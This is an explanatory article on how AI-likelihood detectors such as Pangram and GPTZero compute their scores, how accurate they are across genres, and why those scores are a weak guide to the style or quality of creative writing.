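# AI-likelihood scores as a signal of style and quality in creative writing

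## What an AI-likelihood score is and why it is applied to creative writing

An AI-likelihood score is a number from a program called a detector that estimates how likely it is that a machine wrote a text, or how much of the text a machine wrote. Scores usually run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100%. A detector works from the words alone, without access to the author or earlier drafts. Companies such as Pangram and GPTZero sell detectors to people who want to know whether a machine wrote something. Researchers and developers also use the scores as evidence of a story or poem's style, and sometimes of its quality.

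Take this invented passage of fiction:

> The kitchen smelled of cardamom and old arguments. Mara set the letter down, not gently, not angrily, but with the care of someone who had already said goodbye. Outside, the rain seemed to remember something. She waited, and the silence waited with her.

The meaning of a 96% score from an AI detector depends on which company sells the detector. GPTZero defines its percentage as the program's confidence in its verdict on the whole text, so "100% AI" means the program is nearly certain about the document, but does not mean that every sentence is AI-written. Pangram's *What does your AI detection score mean?* (2026) defines the score as the share of the text that looks AI-written. A score of 30% on a ten-page paper means that roughly three pages show patterns typical of a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. In version 3 of its software,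 Pangram replaced an earlier figure, called average AI likelihood, with the fractions of a text that look AI-written, AI-assisted and human. Pangram scores from different years may therefore not be on the same scale.

On either definition the score is an estimate, and it can change for reasons that have little to do with authorship. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) describes informal trials of Pangram on texts whose history the testers knew. The score of a machine-written text fell from 89% to 65% when they shuffled its paragraphs without changing any sentences. A researcher's own 980-word passage scored 11%, and a longer version, revised and extended with GPT, scored 50%. The trials were too few to establish an error rate, but they give reason not to read the percentage as the share of words written by a machine.

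### Provenance, style and quality

People use the same score to answer three different questions. The first is who or what produced the text. The second is whether the prose has the stylistic habits of machine writing, such as the "not gently, not angrily, but" in the passage about Mara. The third is whether the writing is any good.

The answers about provenance, style and quality can easily differ. Suppose a person writes a ghost story in which blood runs cold, hearts hammer and the narrator wakes up to find it was all a dream, and a detector gives it a score of 2%. The score is right about provenance and probably about style too, since these clichés are much older than chatbots. But the story is still bad, and an editor who took the score as a recommendation would be misled.

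Suppose a developer trains a model further on one novelist's books, and it writes an exact, funny and sad page about a widow sorting her husband's tools. The detector gives the page a 4% likelihood of being AI-written. That score is wrong about the page's origin but may be right about its style, because the page has none of the usual chatbot habits. The score doesn't measure how good the page is.

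Or suppose that a person wrote the passage about Mara after reading so much chatbot prose that they picked up its rhythms. This is plausible. The Week's *Pangram* (2026) quotes the journalist Alex Kirshner, who worries about having "started to internalize" how a chatbot thinks and now rewrites sentences in the hope of satisfying the detector. In this case, a score of 96% would be wrong about who wrote the passage but would still be a fair description of its style.

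There is experimental evidence that text can be machine-written without having the style that AI detectors flag. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave the same human-written openings to pairs of related models and asked for continuations in five genres, including fiction. One model in each pair was a base model, trained only to predict text, and the other was post-trained, or trained further to behave as an assistant. The detector Pangram flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' continuations but only 9.2% of the base models', even after the researchers had filtered out garbled base-model text. As a test of whether a machine wrote the text, Pangram therefore missed about nine in ten of the base-model continuations. Anand and colleagues treat the scores as a signal of style, and on that reading the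 gap suggests that post-training adds something to the prose that detectors pick up.

An AI-likelihood score is also limited as a measure of style. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark that ranks models by how repetitive and formulaic their writing is, tested Pangram on 18 texts by six models from both ends of its ranking. All 18 scored 100% AI, so in this small sample the score did not distinguish more formulaic prose from less formulaic prose.

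Provenance also involves more than one question. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) sorts documents by who wrote the prose and, separately, by who had the ideas. A novelist who takes a plot from a chatbot but writes every sentence has produced human prose with machine ideas, while someone who dictates a plot and pastes in the chatbot's chapters has produced machine prose with human ideas. Readers may well disagree about which of these two people is the author of their book, and a score can't settle that disagreement.

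### Thresholds, errors and associations

Classifying a text by its score requires a threshold, the value above which the text counts as machine-written. If four stories score 0.10, 0.40, 0.80 and 0.95, a threshold of 0.5 flags two of them and a threshold of 0.9 flags one. Thresholds also vary in practice. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) labels a text "AI" at 0.75 and above and "human" at 0.25 and below, with two grades of AI assistance in between. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), which compared machine-written excerpts with the work of writers trained in Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes, used a threshold of 0.9 for an earlier Pangram score to avoid flagging the human writers.

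A false positive is a human text that a detector flags as AI-written, and a false negative is a machine text that it misses. The research group Epoch AI tested three detectors in 2026 on 165 passages of published fiction that predate ChatGPT. Originality.ai flagged 16, a false positive rate of about 10%, while Pangram and GPTZero flagged none. Of 99 passages in which models imitated particular fiction writers, Originality.ai missed five, a false negative rate of about 5%.

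A detector's false positive and false negative rates need to be read together. In *Pangram is not an oracle*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) notes that a program that always answered "authentic" would have no false positives, and one that always answered "synthetic" would have no false negatives. Detector makers choose how to trade one kind of error against the other. Pangram tuned version 3.1 so that a false positive was one-fifth as likely as a false negative, presumably because a false accusation does more harm than a miss.

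Even with a low false positive rate, a large share of a detector's flags can be wrong if machine-written texts are rare. If a magazine receives 1,000 stories, 100 of them machine-written, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 5% flags 95 machine stories and 9 human ones, so 9 of its 104 flags are wrong. If only 10 of the stories are machine-written, it flags nine or ten of those and about ten human ones, so about half its flags are wrong. The best detectors reportedly do much better than this hypothetical one. Masrour and colleagues give a false positive rate of 0.01% for long English creative writing. At that rate, the magazine would wrongly flag about one author in every ten batches of this size. For poetry they give 0.49%, or four or five wrongly flagged poets in every 900.

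Studies that compare scores with human judgements mostly report correlations or odds ratios. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If expert readers call 20 of every 100 phrases in human stories creative, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. An odds ratio of 0.5 for machine stories would halve those odds to 0.125, or about 11 phrases in 100. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, found a similar odds ratio, 0.51, when they compared phrases by the model GPT-5 with phrases by human authors. An odds ratio of 1 means no association. When the predictor varies along a scale, as a detector score does, the odds ratio is for an increase of fixed size, usually one standard deviation (a measure of how widely the values spread).

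*Frontier models need only one text* reports that language models that are more capable overall tend to be better at identifying the source of a text's prose and ideas. The correlation (*r*) is 0.94, which is very strong. Correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relation.

A correlation between detector scores and quality can be misleading when the sample mixes human and machine writing. Suppose ten human stories score near 0 and readers rate them 7 out of 10 on average, while ten machine stories score near 1 and average 5. Across all twenty, the score correlates negatively with the ratings because it separates human from machine stories and readers preferred the human ones. The score may still be useless for choosing between two of the human stories or two of the machine ones. If every machine text scores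 100%, as in *SlopBench*, the scores don't vary, so they can't correlate with quality within that group.

### Creativity and fluency

"Good writing" is a broad term, and studies usually measure a narrower part of it. Psychologists largely agree that creativity requires two things, which *The Language of Creativity* calls originality and effectiveness. Other writers call them novelty and usefulness, or novelty and appropriateness. The second requirement excludes work that is original but nonsensical.

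Saakyan and colleagues adapted this definition so that professional writers could mark creative phrases in fiction. A phrase counted as creative if it made sense by itself, fitted its context and struck the reader as novel. "He tended at cloud finger" is new but doesn't make sense by itself. "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers" uses fairly ordinary word sequences, but an expert reader judged it creative, partly because it foreshadows later events in the story.

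Fluent prose is grammatical, smooth and easy to read, but it isn't necessarily creative. "She filled the kettle and waited for it to boil" is fluent and would suit most stories, but it isn't creative. A poet can deliberately break grammar to make a line more creative, even though this makes it less fluent. Fluency also has a technical sense, which causes confusion when people move between fields. *Creativity in the Here and Now* explains that in creativity tests, fluency is the number of unique ideas a person comes up with in a fixed time. Someone who lists twenty uses for a brick in two minutes is fluent in this sense, even if they haven't written a sentence.

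Quality in the broad sense includes both of these and much else, such as plot, character and whether the ending works. It is hard to measure. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish*, note that labelling passages as good or bad takes expertise, and that language models are doubtful substitutes for experts because they prefer their own writing to that of Nobel Prize winners. A detector returns a number in seconds, which probably explains much of its appeal as a stand-in.

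### Who uses the scores on creative writing

Publishers want to know whether AI was used to write a manuscript. *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing* (Friedman, 2026) reports that Penguin Random House has openly said it uses AI detection, and The Week describes publishing houses that write strict AI clauses into book deals and rely on Pangram to vet manuscripts. Editors can judge the prose by reading it, but they cannot tell from reading whether the author kept to the contract, so the score influences decisions with serious consequences. The Authors Guild's *AI Best Practices for Publishers* reports that publishers have already cancelled several books over suspected AI text.

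Prize organisers also need to know whether a story was written with AI, but often only after the jury has decided that it is good. NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) covers three prizes whose organisers looked into allegations of AI use in 2026. Accusers do not always separate the question of AI use from their criticism of the writing. *The Atlantic* criticised the style and quality of the story that won the Caine Prize for African Writing, saying its narrator "has all the personality of a chatbot", and gave Pangram's result in the next sentence. The prize's organisers investigated and let the award stand.

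Ordinary readers can use the tool too. CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026) reports that the newsletter platform Substack agreed with Pangram in 2026 to let readers scan posts.

Studies use the score for different purposes. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) uses it to judge whether books contain AI-generated text, because there are too many books to ask each author. The study splits each book into chapters, runs them through Pangram, and calculates the share of text segments that Pangram does not label human. If that share exceeds 25%, the study classifies the book as having substantial AI text. Errors about individual books matter little for this purpose, provided that they are rare and not concentrated in one kind of book. Anand and colleagues compare models, so they already know that a machine wrote the text and use the score to study style.

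Developers who tune models to write better also know that the text is AI-generated, and they want it to score low. *Fixing LLM writing with Distribution Fine Tuning* (2026) describes a model trained to match the range of styles in its training texts more closely. As evidence of a "much more human writing style", it reports that Pangram scored a sample of 100 outputs as 100% human. A publisher trying to detect AI text would count all 100 as false negatives. The paper also reports a 164% improvement in creativity, using a different measure.

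## How detectors compute the score

Detectors compute their scores in different ways. The oldest methods measure how predictable a text is to a language model. Most commercial detectors are neural networks trained on labelled examples of human and machine writing, and recent versions of Pangram also estimate how heavily a model has edited a person's prose. The method determines what "60% AI" means and whether a small difference between two scores is meaningful.

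### Predictability

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each position gives every possible next token a probability. A detector of the oldest kind runs a finished text through a model and looks up the probability of each token that actually comes next. The mean log-likelihood of a text $x$ with $L$ tokens is the average of the logarithms of those probabilities:

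$$\ell(x)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})$$

Here $x_{<i}$ stands for everything before token $i$. Perplexity is $e^{-\ell(x)}$. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's next-token predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Very predictable text has a mean log-likelihood just below 0 and a perplexity just above 1.

The simplest detector puts a threshold on this average and labels anything more predictable as machine-written. It does surprisingly well on stories. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested it on human stories from a Reddit writing forum and on stories by five models that are small by today's standards. The paper measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen machine text gets a more machine-like score than a randomly chosen human one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Averaged across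 the five models, the AUROC was 0.95 for stories and 0.83 for news articles. The test favored the detector, which could use the same model that had written the text.

DetectGPT itself, the method that Mitchell and colleagues proposed, compares a passage with slight rewrites of itself. A second model, T5, blanks out two-word spans until 15% of the words are gone and then fills the gaps with words of its own. It does this 100 times. The detector computes the log-likelihood of the original and of each rewrite $\tilde{x}_j$, and takes the difference:

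$$d(x)=\log p(x)-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p(\tilde{x}_j)$$

It then divides by the standard deviation of the rewrites' log-likelihoods. The reasoning is that a model's own output sits near a local peak of the model's probability function, so almost any change makes it less likely, while a change to human prose may make it more or less likely. The gain was large for news (0.83 to 0.97) and slight for stories (0.95 to 0.97).

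A hundred rewrites per passage is slow. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, got rid of them by using information that the model produces anyway. They keep the passage fixed and look at the alternatives the model would have allowed at each position. If someone picked a token at random at every position, following the model's own probabilities, the total log-likelihood of those picks would have some mean $\tilde{\mu}$ and some standard deviation $\tilde{\sigma}$. The score is the distance of the real passage from that mean:

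$$d(x)=\frac{\log p(x)-\tilde{\mu}}{\tilde{\sigma}}$$

In tests, Fast-DetectGPT gave machine passages scores around 3 and human ones scores close to 0, and it ran about 340 times faster than DetectGPT. It also performed better on text from ChatGPT and GPT-4, where the detector had no access to the source model and used a smaller open model instead. Its AUROC on that text was 0.93, compared with 0.72 for DetectGPT.

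All of these methods have trouble with prompted text because the detector receives only the response, not the prompt. In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The result was standard chatbot prose ("it seemed as if the stars themselves whispered their secrets"), but its perplexity was well above the average for human writing because capybaras and black holes rarely appear together. A detector that used only perplexity would classify the passage as human, as DetectGPT did.

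Their own method, Binoculars, divides the text's log-perplexity by a baseline called cross-perplexity, which needs two closely related models, $M_1$ and $M_2$:

$$B(x)=\frac{\log \mathrm{PPL}_{M_1}(x)}{\log \text{X-PPL}_{M_1,M_2}(x)},\qquad \log \text{X-PPL}=-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{v}M_1(v\mid x_{<i})\log M_2(v\mid x_{<i})$$

The inner sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary and measures how improbable one model's predictions are under the other at that point in the text. An odd subject makes both models' predictions less certain, so the baseline rises along with the perplexity and the ratio stays low. The capybara passage scored 0.73, well under the threshold of 0.901, and Binoculars correctly labelled it machine-written. A low Binoculars score indicates machine-written text, whereas most detectors give such text a high score, so *DACTYL* (2025) multiplies the Binoculars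 score by −1 to match them.

### One sentence worked by hand

Suppose that each word in "She filled the kettle with water" is one token and that the model allows only two or three words at each position. The probabilities are invented.

| Options and their probabilities | Word in the sentence | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| She 0.5, He 0.3, Mara 0.2 | She | −0.69 |
| found 0.5, filled 0.3, lifted 0.2 | filled | −1.20 |
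| the 0.9, a 0.1 | the | −0.11 |
| kettle 0.5, sink 0.3, jug 0.2 | kettle | −0.69 |
| with 0.9, from 0.1 | with | −0.11 |
| water 0.9, gin 0.1 | water | −0.11 |

The log-probabilities add up to −2.91. Dividing by six gives a mean log-likelihood of −0.48, and the perplexity is $e^{0.48}$, or 1.62. If the last word is "gin" instead, its log-probability is −2.30, so the total falls to −5.10 and the mean to −0.85. The perplexity rises to 2.34, so on perplexity alone the sentence with "gin" looks more human.

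DetectGPT compares a sentence's log-likelihood with the average log-likelihood of its rewrites. If three rewrites of the water sentence have log-likelihoods of −3.4, −4.1 and −5.1, they average −4.2. The original's log-likelihood is 1.3 higher, so rewriting made the sentence less likely, as expected of machine text. If three rewrites of the gin sentence have log-likelihoods of −2.9, −5.4 and −6.7, they average −5.0, and the original's is 0.1 lower. That difference is close to zero, as expected of human text.

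For Fast-DetectGPT, a random pick at a position with three options has an expected log-probability of −1.03 (0.5 × −0.69 + 0.3 × −1.20 + 0.2 × −1.61). At a position with two options, it is −0.325. The sentence has three positions of each kind, so its expected total is −4.06, and adding the variances in the same way gives a standard deviation of 1.30. The water sentence therefore scores (−2.91 + 4.06) ÷ 1.30, or about 0.9, and the gin sentence scores about −0.8. The water sentence falls well below the 3 typical of machine text only because it is so short. If the same pattern continued for 72 words, the numerator would grow by a factor of 12 but the standard deviation only by the square root of 12, so the score would be about 3.1.

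Binoculars needs a second model. If that model gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 where the first gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and 0.8 and 0.2 where the first gives 0.9 and 0.1, the log cross-perplexity is 0.71. The water sentence then scores 0.48 ÷ 0.71, or 0.68, which is under the threshold, so it is classified as "machine". The gin sentence scores 0.85 ÷ 0.71, or 1.20, and is classified as "human".

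A chatbot would write the gin sentence if someone asked it for a story about a drinker. Binoculars does not help here, because a single odd word at the end comes too late to affect the predictions before it. It can help when an odd subject runs through a whole passage, because the earlier words then affect the later predictions.

### How the probability methods fare now

In 2026, researchers use these methods mostly as baselines. *SPADE* (2026) runs both Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, with newer pairs of models (LLaMA 3.1 and Qwen3) alongside the Falcon pair that Binoculars originally used. Some new detectors also build on these methods. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) gives the formula for one of them, DNA-DetectLLM, which adds a second term to the Binoculars ratio. This term is the surprise that would remain if the model's most likely token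 stood at every position.

Two weaknesses limit the use of these methods on real submissions. First, the detector seldom has access to the model that wrote the text, and the model it uses instead may be a poor match. Second, human text can be predictable too. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, point out that perplexity methods fail on human documents that were in a model's training data, such as the Declaration of Independence. They would presumably also fail on the opening of a much-quoted novel. Emi and Spero founded Pangram and had a rival product to sell, but the problem they describe follows directly from the formula.

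### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns the difference between human and machine text from examples. It turns the tokens into lists of numbers, passes them through a neural network and ends with one number for each label, $z_{\text{human}}$ and $z_{\text{AI}}$. A standard function called softmax converts these into a score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score}=\frac{e^{z_{\text{AI}}}}{e^{z_{\text{human}}}+e^{z_{\text{AI}}}}$$

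The code for tabularisai's *ai-text-detection*, an open classifier, applies this step to at most the first 512 tokens of a text. The score depends only on the gap between the two numbers. A gap of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a gap of 2 gives 0.88, 5 gives 0.993 and 8 gives 0.9997.

What such a classifier detects depends on its training examples. Emi and Spero began with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, before ChatGPT could have written any of them. These included 7 million from books and 300,000 pieces of creative writing. For each human document they used in training, they had a language model write a "synthetic mirror", a text on the same topic and of about the same length. Sometimes the prompt included the opening of the original so that the model would continue in a similar style. Without this pairing, a classifier can learn to sort texts by topic rather than by who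 wrote them. If the human stories in the training set were mostly about divorce and the machine ones mostly about lighthouses, it could score well in training by labeling every story about a lighthouse as machine-written.

Adding more random examples stopped helping early on. Accuracy levelled off at around 40,000 examples per type of writing, and a million examples in total could not push it past 98%. Most documents were simply too easy to teach the network anything more. Emi and Spero's answer was hard negative mining, which goes as follows:

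1. Train a first classifier on a modest set of human texts and their mirrors.
2. Run it over the large pool of human documents and collect the ones that it wrongly labels as AI.
3. Have language models write a mirror for each of these.
4. Add the misjudged texts and their mirrors to the training set, retrain, and repeat until the classifier stops improving.

The classifier was trained on thousands of the human texts that most resembled machine prose, each paired with a machine text on the same subject. Its false positive rate on creative writing excluded from this training then fell from 1.51% to 0.02%.

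The only labels in this procedure are "human" and "AI", so the score can be related to writing quality only indirectly, through whatever writing habits differ between the two groups of texts.

GPTZero has published much less about its method. According to Emi and Spero, its original version combined perplexity with "burstiness", the variation in perplexity within a text. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024), which used GPTZero to scan articles, had to treat it as a black box. GPTZero's *How do I turn the probabilities from your API into outcomes?* (2025) does describe the output, which consists of probabilities for three classes: human only, mixed and AI only. The class with the highest probability is the verdict, and that probability is GPTZero's confidence in it. Customers can set their own rules, such as overriding any "AI" or "mixed" verdict whose probability is below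 80%, so two magazines that use GPTZero could treat the same story differently.

### Estimating how much AI edited a text

Two-thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT involved modifying text that the user supplied, according to an OpenAI study that Pangram cites. If a novelist pastes in a chapter and asks for smoother sentences, every sentence that comes back is partly hers and partly the model's. Pangram calls this homogeneous mixed text, as opposed to a document with some human paragraphs and some machine ones. A classifier with the labels "human", "mixed" and "AI" can't distinguish a chapter with corrected commas from one to which a model has added new description.

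Katherine Thai and colleagues at Pangram and the University of Maryland developed EditLens, which scores the degree of AI involvement in a text instead of assigning it a label. To train it, they had language models edit human texts lightly or heavily and measured how much each result differed from its original. EditLens then learned to estimate that difference from the edited text alone. Its score runs from 0 for fully human text to 1 for fully machine-generated text. Pangram built version 3 of its detector on this work. *Seeing in Pangram Space* (Masrour, Thai and Emi, 2026) explains that the model sorts a text into one of several buckets of AI involvement and then reduces the buckets to a single number.

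The cut-off points on that scale are a matter of choice. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) used an open version of EditLens and treated scores below 0.16 as human, 0.16 to 0.63 as AI-edited and anything higher as AI-generated. Pangram 3.3, which rescaled its scores to make them easier to interpret, set the upper limit for human text at 0.25. A story scoring 0.2 would therefore count as AI-edited on the first scale but human on the second.

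A single degree also hides how the editing was distributed. *MixDetect* (2026) treats the overall amount of AI editing as the product of scope, meaning how much of the text the model touched, and intensity, meaning how strongly it changed those parts. A story in which a model lightly reworked 60% of the words (intensity 0.5) scores 0.30, and so does a story in which it completely replaced 30% of them. An editor might judge these two cases differently. MixDetect's overall figure agrees closely with EditLens (rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.94), so the same ambiguity probably applies to EditLens. The figure otherwise changed in sensible ways, rising after further AI editing, falling when people edited machine text, and hardly moving when people edited human text.

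### Windows and how detectors combine them

A story is usually longer than a detector can process at once, so the software cuts it into windows, scores each one and combines the results. *Pangram 4* (Utomo, 2026) presents the company's own description of how version 4, which Pangram released in July 2026, does this. The software cuts the text into overlapping windows of 512 tokens, roughly a page and a half of a paperback. For each token, it estimates the probabilities that the passage is human, AI-assisted or AI-generated, and it averages the estimates where windows overlap. It also estimates the level of AI involvement in each window and whether the window has mixed authorship. A further statistical model uses these estimates to select the most plausible sequence of labels for the whole document. Finally, the software rounds the labels to whole sentences, with a minimum run of about two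 sentences.

The detector reports what share of a document's characters are human, AI-assisted and AI-generated. If at least 90% are human, the verdict is "Human", and if at least 80% are AI-generated, it is "AI". Everything else is "Mixed", so a story that is 88% human gets the same verdict as one that is 75% AI-generated. The detector needs at least 50 words and is meant for prose in full sentences, so it can't score haiku and may not suit many other poems.

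The software reads each sentence together with its neighbours, so a sentence has no fixed score. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* also found that identical sentences changed category in Pangram 4.1 when the text around them changed. The paper tested a published article from 2024 that openly quotes ChatGPT at length. Pangram called the whole document 93% human, and some of the ChatGPT quotations fell in segments it labelled human with high confidence. Utomo quotes a Reddit user who saw the opposite effect while checking a student's work. One section came back as 7.83% possible AI use. A second section, made up of most of the first plus some new paragraphs, came back as 99.9%, and paragraphs that had been green were now red. Utomo advises scanning the whole document once, which seems sound for fiction too, because an editor who tests only a suspicious page may get a different result for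 that page than a full scan would give.

How a detector combines windows can change the result as much as the windows themselves. Suppose a short story has four equal windows with these scores and labels: 0.02 (human), 0.04 (human), 0.60 (moderately AI-assisted) and 0.98 (AI-generated). The average score is 0.41 and the maximum is 0.98. The share of AI-generated text is 25%, and the share of windows with any label other than "human" is 50%.

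Each of these summaries is or has been in use. Pangram's older versions reported an average and a maximum. AI News Audit's *AI Detection Metrics Explained*, a guide to a study of newspapers, lists an overall score and the highest score of any chunk. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* uses the share of windows not labelled human, so a lightly assisted window counts as much as a fully generated one. Pangram has also offered a short endpoint that analyzes only the first 512 tokens, so it would miss AI-generated text that begins in the second chapter of a novel.

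Scoring a long book by its highest-scoring window risks a false positive. If a detector wrongly flags one human-written window in 1,000, and the errors are independent, a human-written novel with 100 windows has about a 10% chance of containing at least one flagged window. One flagged window would move the novel from "no AI text" to "light AI text" on the book-market study's scale. But it would be only 1% of the novel's windows, far below the 25% that counts as substantial, so the study's upper category deserves more weight than its lower one.

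Software updates add to the uncertainty. In May 2026, Masrour and colleagues changed how Pangram 3.3 divides documents longer than 450 words but left the underlying model unchanged. Version 3 was due to remain available only until the end of September, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* (2026). Many published studies of fiction used version 3 or earlier versions, and repeating them with version 4 could give somewhat different numbers.

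### What "60% AI" can mean

Depending on the product and the field that someone reads, the same figure can stand for any of the following.

| Where the 60% comes from | What it means |
|---|---|
| GPTZero's probability for "AI only" | On similar documents, this verdict is right about 60% of the time |
| Pangram 4's AI-generated share | 60% of the characters lie in passages labelled AI-generated, and the verdict is "Mixed" |
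| Pangram 4's score for one segment | A blended estimate of how far AI was involved in that segment |
| The book-market study's score for a book | 60% of the windows have some label other than "human" |
| MixDetect's overall figure | Scope times intensity, for instance 75% of the text at an intensity of 0.8 |

Pangram 4's segment score is the easiest of these to misread. Utomo gives the formula:

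$$\text{score}=P(\text{AI-generated})+0.5\times P(\text{AI-assisted})$$

A segment with a 60% probability of being AI-generated and a 40% probability of being human scores 0.60. So does a segment with a 20% probability of being AI-generated and an 80% probability of being AI-assisted. The first result leaves open whether a person or a machine wrote the passage, while the second rules out an unaided human and means that a machine probably edited a person's writing. The company describes the score as "not the probability of the displayed discrete label". The "High", "Medium" or "Low" confidence beside it isn't a calibrated probability either, but reflects how sharply the model's estimates favour one answer.

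A detector's score can be a dependable signal even if it is not a probability. *Frontier models need only one text* checked Pangram 4.1's scores and labels against documents of known origin and found that Pangram was rarely wrong when it reported AI. It would still be a mistake to tell an author that a score of 0.60 means there is a 60% chance they used AI.

### Why scores pile up at the ends

Middling scores are uncommon for text that is wholly human or wholly machine-written. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Pangram scored 97% of the excerpts by ordinarily prompted models above the study's threshold of 0.9, and none of those by human writers. But only 3% of the excerpts by models trained further on a single author's books crossed the threshold. Utomo reports that in company tests, Pangram 4 labeled all but 41 of a million human-written web texts "Human".

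Scores crowd near 0 and 1 because of how classifiers are trained. The usual training penalty for a human text with score $s$ is $-\log(1-s)$, which approaches zero as $s$ does but never reaches it. The network can therefore always reduce the penalty by widening the gap between its two output numbers, and softmax converts every wide gap into a score close to 0 or 1. Widening the gap from 5 to 8, for example, only raises the score from 0.993 to 0.9997.

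A detector could separate human from machine texts perfectly and still rank the human stories among themselves more or less at random. Suppose one human-written story scores 0.004 and another scores 0.012. The threefold difference is little evidence that the second story is more like machine writing, more formulaic, or worse. The training penalties for the two scores are about 0.004 and 0.012, compared with 0.69 for a text scored at 0.5, so training did almost nothing to put the two stories in the right order. Accuracy tests would not reveal a wrong order either, because swapping the two scores leaves the AUROC unchanged, provided that both are below every machine text's score.

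The gap between the two stories' scores is also much smaller than the changes caused by reordering paragraphs or using a new software version. If the editor uses Pangram 4's document result, both stories will probably come back as 100% human, leaving no difference to compare.

When the difference is larger, such as 0.01 for one story and 0.55 for the other on a scale like EditLens's, the second story has more of the marks of AI editing, and an editor could reasonably ask its author about that. Probability methods also spread human texts out more, because perplexity isn't capped at 1. An editor could use them to rank the two stories, but only by predictability. The gin sentence would always rank above the water sentence, even if the story needed the water sentence.

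## Tests of accuracy across genres, lengths and model families

Researchers can measure a detector's accuracy only if they know whether a person or a model wrote each test text. They usually take the human texts from before November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and have models write the others. Detector companies run many of the largest tests themselves. Academics and research groups with no detector to sell have run others, and their results don't always match the companies' results.

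### Novels and five other genres

For an independent test of AI detectors, reported in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) collected 1,992 human passages written before 2020. A thousand were excerpts from English novels on Project Gutenberg, all published before 2000, and the rest were news articles, blog posts, résumés, and reviews of products and restaurants. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart to every passage, on the same topic and at about the same length. Jabarian and Imas ran all the human and AI texts through GPTZero, Originality.ai, Pangram and an older open detector called RoBERTa.

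The companies' detectors score on different scales, so Jabarian and Imas picked a separate threshold for each detector and genre, chosen to give the largest gap between the share of machine texts caught and the share of human texts wrongly flagged. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the false positive rate, and the second is the false negative rate for whichever of the four models produced the texts the detector missed most often.

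| Genre (average words per human text) | GPTZero | Originality.ai | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novels (967) | 0.45% / 3.2% | 0.25% / 0.6% | 0% / 0% |
| Résumés (790) | 0% / 0% | 0.13% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| News (460) | 1.0% / 1.7% | 0.26% / 1.0% | 0.08% / 0.3% |
| Blogs (199) | 0.5% / 4.5% | 0% / 2.1% | 0% / 1.0% |
| Restaurant reviews (133) | 1.0% / 7.0% | 2.2% / 4.5% | 0.75% / 2.0% |
| Product reviews (80) | 2.4% / 5.0% | 1.7% / 1.6% | 0.5% / 0.5% |

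The commercial detectors did well on novels and worst on reviews, which were also the shortest texts. RoBERTa wrongly flagged 53% of the novel excerpts as AI-generated, so it is too unreliable for this purpose.

The figures for novels probably overstate the detectors' accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds on the same passages they used for the test. For Originality.ai on novels, the best threshold was 0.003, which nobody would pick in advance. At an ordinary threshold of 0.5, across all genres, Originality.ai missed 37% of Claude Opus 4's texts and 16% of GPT-4.1's. It ranked Opus 4's novel excerpts above the human ones almost perfectly (an AUROC of 0.9999), but their average score was only 0.42 higher. A detector can rank nearly every machine story above every human one and still miss a third of the machine stories if the threshold is badly set. Pangram and GPTZero did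 better at 0.5. Pangram flagged no human passages and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of each model's texts, while GPTZero flagged 0.7% of human passages and missed between 0.3% and 2.9% of each model's texts.

The novels are also a problem because most books on Project Gutenberg are old enough to be out of copyright, and a model asked for a passage in 2025 doesn't write like a nineteenth-century novelist. The detectors may have relied partly on the age of the prose, or on the missing full stops in some of the human excerpts. The books in the benchmark that Emi and Spero published for Pangram also came from Project Gutenberg, so the company may well have trained its detector on similar novels.

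Jabarian and Imas also measured how many AI texts each detector misses when a customer limits its false positive rate. With a limit of 0.5%, Pangram missed at most 0.35% of any model's texts and Originality.ai missed between 0.8% and 23%. GPTZero missed every AI text. Its false positive rate stayed at 0.7% at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so it could meet the limit only by flagging nothing.

### Contemporary fiction and poetry

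Epoch AI's 2026 test comes closer to what a magazine receives, because its human fiction came from published short-story writers and its passages were about 500 words long. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 16 of the 165 human fiction passages as AI-written, but only three of the 330 passages from blogs and scientific papers. Jabarian and Imas had found a false positive rate of 0.25% for the same company's detector on old novels. The detector may have changed between the two tests, but recent literary fiction may also be harder for it to classify.

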